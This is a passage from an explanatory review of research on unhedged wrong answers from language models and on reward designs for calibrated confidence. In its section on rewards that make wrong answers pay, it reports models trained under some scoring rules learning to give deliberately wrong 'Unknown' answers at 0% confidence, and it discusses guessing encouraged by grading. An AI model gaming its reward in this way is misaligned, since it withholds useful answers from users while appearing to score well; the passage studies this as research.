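*Wrong with Confidence* measured unprompted hedging. In May 2026 the researchers asked five downloadable models 142 factual questions: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia. They didn't test any of the private models behind the leading chatbots.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 3's share was 80.9%, so two generations of models from one company can differ by 20 points.

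Hedges appeared more often on wrong answers (24.7%) than on right ones (11.1%), but they were a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Their AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

Only 2.1% of the wrong answers had a strengthener such as "definitely", while 73.2% fell into a middle category made up mainly of plain statements. This is the pattern to expect from a reward that penalizes both hedges and strengtheners. For readers, plain wrong answers are hardly better than emphatic ones, since Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on plain answers almost as often as on those with a strengthener.

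The questions came in a complete version and an incomplete one that left out essential information. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" doesn't name the chief. When the question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. They pointed out the missing information or stated their assumptions in only 5.7% of those guesses. Of the wrong answers, 77.7% had no hedge when the question was complete and 72.7% when it was incomplete, so the incomplete questions did not inflate the share of unhedged mistakes.

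Other choices may have raised the figure. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages extra words, and turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. They also put mild qualifiers such as "likely" in the middle category, so some answers they counted as unhedged expressed slight doubt.

The study shows that these models' wording is a poor guide to their accuracy. It can't show that a hedge penalty is the reason, because it didn't include versions of the models from before they were trained on raters' judgments.

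### Other reasons for unhedged mistakes

Models might answer without hedging because the text they learned from is written that way. An encyclopedia, for example, gives a canal's opening date without saying how sure its editors are. Zhou and colleagues point out that models learn mostly from written text on the internet, while hedges are common in speech. They suggest adding podcasts and conversations to the training data.

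The older evidence fits this explanation badly. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated when it had learned only from text, and the base GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models used more hedges than strengtheners. But those models had been asked to say how certain they were. Their training text could still explain why models rarely mention doubt unless asked.

Right-or-wrong grading could matter too. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests which give no credit for abstaining encourage models to guess. That explains why a model names a tribe without knowing which chief the user means. It doesn't explain why the model leaves out "I'm guessing", because a grader that looks only at the answer gives the same mark with or without those words. But some graders are language models that reject right answers for being hedged, and grading by these models is itself a penalty on hedging.

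Developers may also remove hedges on purpose. Readers learn nothing about a particular answer from a warning that appears on every answer, so a company could reasonably ask raters to penalize such warnings. If the raters or the reward model then fail to distinguish these warnings from informative hedges, training will remove the useful hedges too.

The models in *Wrong with Confidence* still gave caveats about safety. When an anonymous user asked a question with a safety aspect, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, 90.8% of the answers included a warning. Any pressure against caveats therefore either didn't apply to safety warnings or was offset by something else. Developers could easily have encouraged safety warnings while discouraging expressions of doubt about facts, since the two serve different purposes.

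Finally, models may be bad at putting uncertainty into words, however they are rewarded. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, sets of 100 probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system. The models didn't have to admit any doubt of their own. They only had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the forecast was.

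The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but their phrases often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore attribute it to how the models turn numbers into words. If they are right, removing the hedge penalty would bring back hedges but wouldn't ensure that the models hedged the answers they should.

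The uncertainty task was a hard test, however, because a sensible person might call all of its forecasts fairly certain. For an event with about a 50% chance, the standard deviation of the probabilities ranged from roughly 7 percentage points in the least certain forecasts to less than 2 in the most certain. The experiment also didn't include versions of the models without training on raters' judgments, so it can't rule out that this training had already changed how the models use such phrases.

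## Whether training can reward calibrated answers instead

A model will learn which answers to hedge only if its reward depends on how well its confidence matches the truth, so removing the hedge penalty wouldn't be enough. One way is to have the model give its percentage confidence with every answer and grade that percentage with a proper scoring rule.

### Paying for an accurate percentage

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers a question and states its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome:

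reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 100% gives an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% gives 0.36. A reward that depends only on the outcome would average 0.60 in both cases, so it wouldn't favor either figure.

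The *p*² term rewards a model for choosing its best answer, because an honest model's average reward rises with its chance of being right. It also rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose two models are each right half the time. One reports 50% confidence every time and gets an average reward of 0.25. The other correctly reports 90% for half of its answers and 10% for the rest, and gets an average of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, although both are equally well calibrated.

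Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. The table also shows average results on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
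|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37, the same as the model in the second row. The second-row model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

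The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar kinds of question and lowered accuracy by less than a point. But on the other question sets, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 points, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

The calibration reward improved calibration more than prompting did. When the researchers prompted the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

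### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

A scoring rule can encourage wrong answers if it rewards correct ones too little or not at all. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions like those in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

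| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes an honest model's average reward to *p*(2*p* − 1), where *p* is its chance of being correct. This is negative when *p* is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that giving up earns more whenever *p* is below about 0.65. This incentive explains why accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions. By the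 end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The problem doesn't always appear. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. The models were small, and larger ones might learn to exploit such loopholes more or less often.

A user might well prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 20% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues counted "Unknown" as wrong and left open whether a model should decline or offer a doubtful guess.

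### Grading that makes guessing pay

Most tests of language models also count "I don't know" as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that this teaches models to guess. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score. Developers choose and adjust models partly by their test scores, so the tests affect training even when they aren't part of it.

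The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a user wants an answer only if it has more than a probability *t* of being right. The test then gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering earns more than declining only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The preprint gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match the formula. Teachers have long used such penalties in exams. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the questions of the main tests that developers already compete on.

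The later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple way to reduce errors. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined when its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

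| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

GPT-5 made about two thirds fewer errors, but it would look worse on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised all four models' scores, whether the penalty for an error was zero or one point. Kalai and colleagues report that stating the one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the method.

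The models still guessed too often when the penalty for errors was high. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method and would have done better by declining every question.

### Replies to the proposal

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but argues that limits on what models can learn guarantee some false answers anyway. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the preprint, says false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure. A model could avoid all errors by declining every question. It is harder to recognise the wrong answers without losing many right ones, and the negative scores suggest that penalties alone don't solve that problem.

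Another objection is that training with one fixed penalty produces a model with one attitude to risk. Someone playing a quiz may want any answer with at least an even chance of being right, while someone checking a lift's weight limit needs near certainty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues tried to train a model on thresholds stated in the prompt, but the model didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The paper proposes a training method to overcome this.

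A stated percentage can also serve both users, since each can apply their own threshold to it. Tan and colleagues proved that the two approaches are closely related. Suppose a test picks a threshold *t* at random, with probability density proportional to 1 − *t*, so that low thresholds are more likely. If the test submits the model's answer whenever its stated confidence is above *t*, the model's average score equals Damani and colleagues' reward.

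Penalties for errors also do not address how answers are worded. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they grade responses only as right answers, wrong answers or refusals, and do not treat phrases such as "I would guess" separately. A model trained this way might decline to estimate a distance when "I'm not sure, but it's about 170 km" would have been more useful.

### Repairing the reward model

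Calibration rewards and error penalties suit questions whose answers a program can check. Developers who still need a reward model for other qualities can try to remove its bias against answers that express doubt.

Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher ratings to answers with high confidence scores. Damani and colleagues describe them as changing the reward model's training to include stated confidence scores. Such examples can train a reward model to raise its rating of a good answer when the stated confidence is high, and to lower its rating of a bad one. The reward model still has to distinguish good answers from bad ones, so this should work best on subjects where it already does this reliably.

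Fein and colleagues instead altered finished reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and calculates the reward from the last set. The researchers recorded these activations for many answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The average difference between the two groups gave them a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations of every answer the model scored:

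new activations = old activations − *α* × (amount of hedging direction) × (hedging direction)

*α* sets the strength of the correction. If the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and hedging affected only the first, full strength (*α* = 1) would change them to (0, 4) and half strength to (1.5, 4).

The correction reduced the bias in all five reward models. Each model then tended to score the direct version of a right answer above the hedged one when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and below it when it had ranked them wrongly, which is close to what a good scorer would do. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The correction also raised the models' scores for hedged answers in general, so too strong a version could encourage needless hedging.

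A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence was less dependable. The table shows the correlation between each model's preferred label and whether it had ranked the right answer first (1 is perfect).

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
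| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the first model's correlation but removed useful information from the other two, so developers would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each model. Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it's unclear how much its answers would improve.

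### Changing what raters do

Developers could also improve the judgments that reward models learn from by showing raters a verified reference answer, so they can reward hedges on wrong answers but not on right ones. The nine people in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* had a reference answer and accepted hedged answers about as often as plain ones. But there was no comparison group without a reference, so we can't tell how much it helped.

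Feedback on past ratings would show raters when they had trusted a confident answer that was wrong. Sah and colleagues' participants turned against an overconfident advisor when they got feedback on the advisor's accuracy. But raters usually don't know which model wrote an answer, so they would have to learn more generally that a confident tone is weak evidence of accuracy.

The easiest change developers could make is to instruct raters to consider whether an answer's confidence is justified. Some prompts reduced language-model judges' bias against hedges without removing it, but people may follow instructions better. Instructions should work best alongside verified answers, which let raters see whether the doubt is justified.

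### Questions without an answer key

The calibration reward needs someone or something to decide whether each answer is right. If a rater decides, the model earns the most reward by stating the probability that the rater will accept the answer, which may be higher than the probability that the answer is true.

Suppose raters accept every right answer and accept wrong ones as often as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, which was 46.7% of the time before the model's training and 70.2% afterwards. A proper scoring rule based on the raters' judgments would then reward overconfidence. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the model would score highest by claiming 73% confidence at the first rate and 85% at the second.

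A well-calibrated program might replace the answer key as the source of rewards in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one built by their company, FuturixAI, in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). The program estimates the probability that an answer is right without seeing the correct one. The researchers calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, then used its estimates as the reward for training a small Qwen model. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with an answer key (76.9%). Random rewards raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

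The program did worse on problems that the model usually failed, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor rewarded accuracy, not stated confidence, but a model trained to match these estimates would learn to overstate its confidence on the problems where doubt matters most. The calibration also used problems with known answers, and such answers are harder to collect for questions like whether to change careers.

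### Turning a percentage into a sentence

A model that states accurate percentages may still write misleading sentences. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the gap between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives it. They asked each question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the first. For an answer with a single claim:

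faithfulness = 1 − |how sure it sounds − share of new answers that don't contradict it|

If an answer sounds 95% sure but 8 of the 20 new answers contradict it, its faithfulness is 1 − |0.95 − 0.60| = 0.65. The researchers weighted each level of consistency equally when averaging the results, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

Without special instructions, the models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking the models to hedge where appropriate raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and left inconsistent ones unhedged.

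Those models are now old. A model might also use words like "perhaps" consistently, even if it uses them differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they calculated the model's average consistency when it used that phrase, then checked how well this average predicted its consistency elsewhere.

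For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set. The error was larger on different sets for every model. A user who learned how to interpret "I think" in a model's answers about history could therefore misread the same words in an answer about medicine.

The models were better at keeping their phrases in order from least to most sure, but mainly because they separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones. For Qwen3-32B, the orders on different sets correlated at 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether a model hedges seems to be more informative than which hedge it uses.

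Both studies measured whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are right. A model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident, so it could state that mistake without a hedge even if its wording perfectly matched its measured confidence.

Developers can train or edit the wording separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that brought the wording of five downloadable models closer to their confidence. The main tests used three small language models in place of human readers, although the researchers also compared these models' judgments with people's. Showing the confidence as a percentage is simpler and avoids the choice of phrase, but it can make ordinary conversation awkward.

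### When users prefer the surer answer

Developers usually combine several rewards, and a calibration reward can lose some of its effect when another reward favours confidence. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of *b* × *q* for stated confidence. The average reward becomes:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)² + *bq*

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p* + *b*/2, or 100% if that sum exceeds 1. A bonus of 0.2 would lead the model to overstate its confidence by 10 percentage points. Such a bonus is plausible if developers use an uncorrected reward model like those Leng and colleagues tested.

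Even if training no longer gave confident answers a bonus, customers would still favor them. Most students in Price and Stone's study preferred the overconfident financial advisor, and advisors in Radzevick and Moore's became more overconfident when they competed for customers. If one of two equally accurate chatbots reports 95% confidence where the other reports 75%, users who can't check the answers may choose the first, so a developer could lose customers by training the better-calibrated model.

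A calibrated chatbot might do better against a rival that gave no percentages, since most of Gaertig and Simmons's participants chose an advisor who gave an approximate probability over one who made a prediction with certainty. But on questions with a settled answer, users may still choose the chatbot that answers without a percentage.
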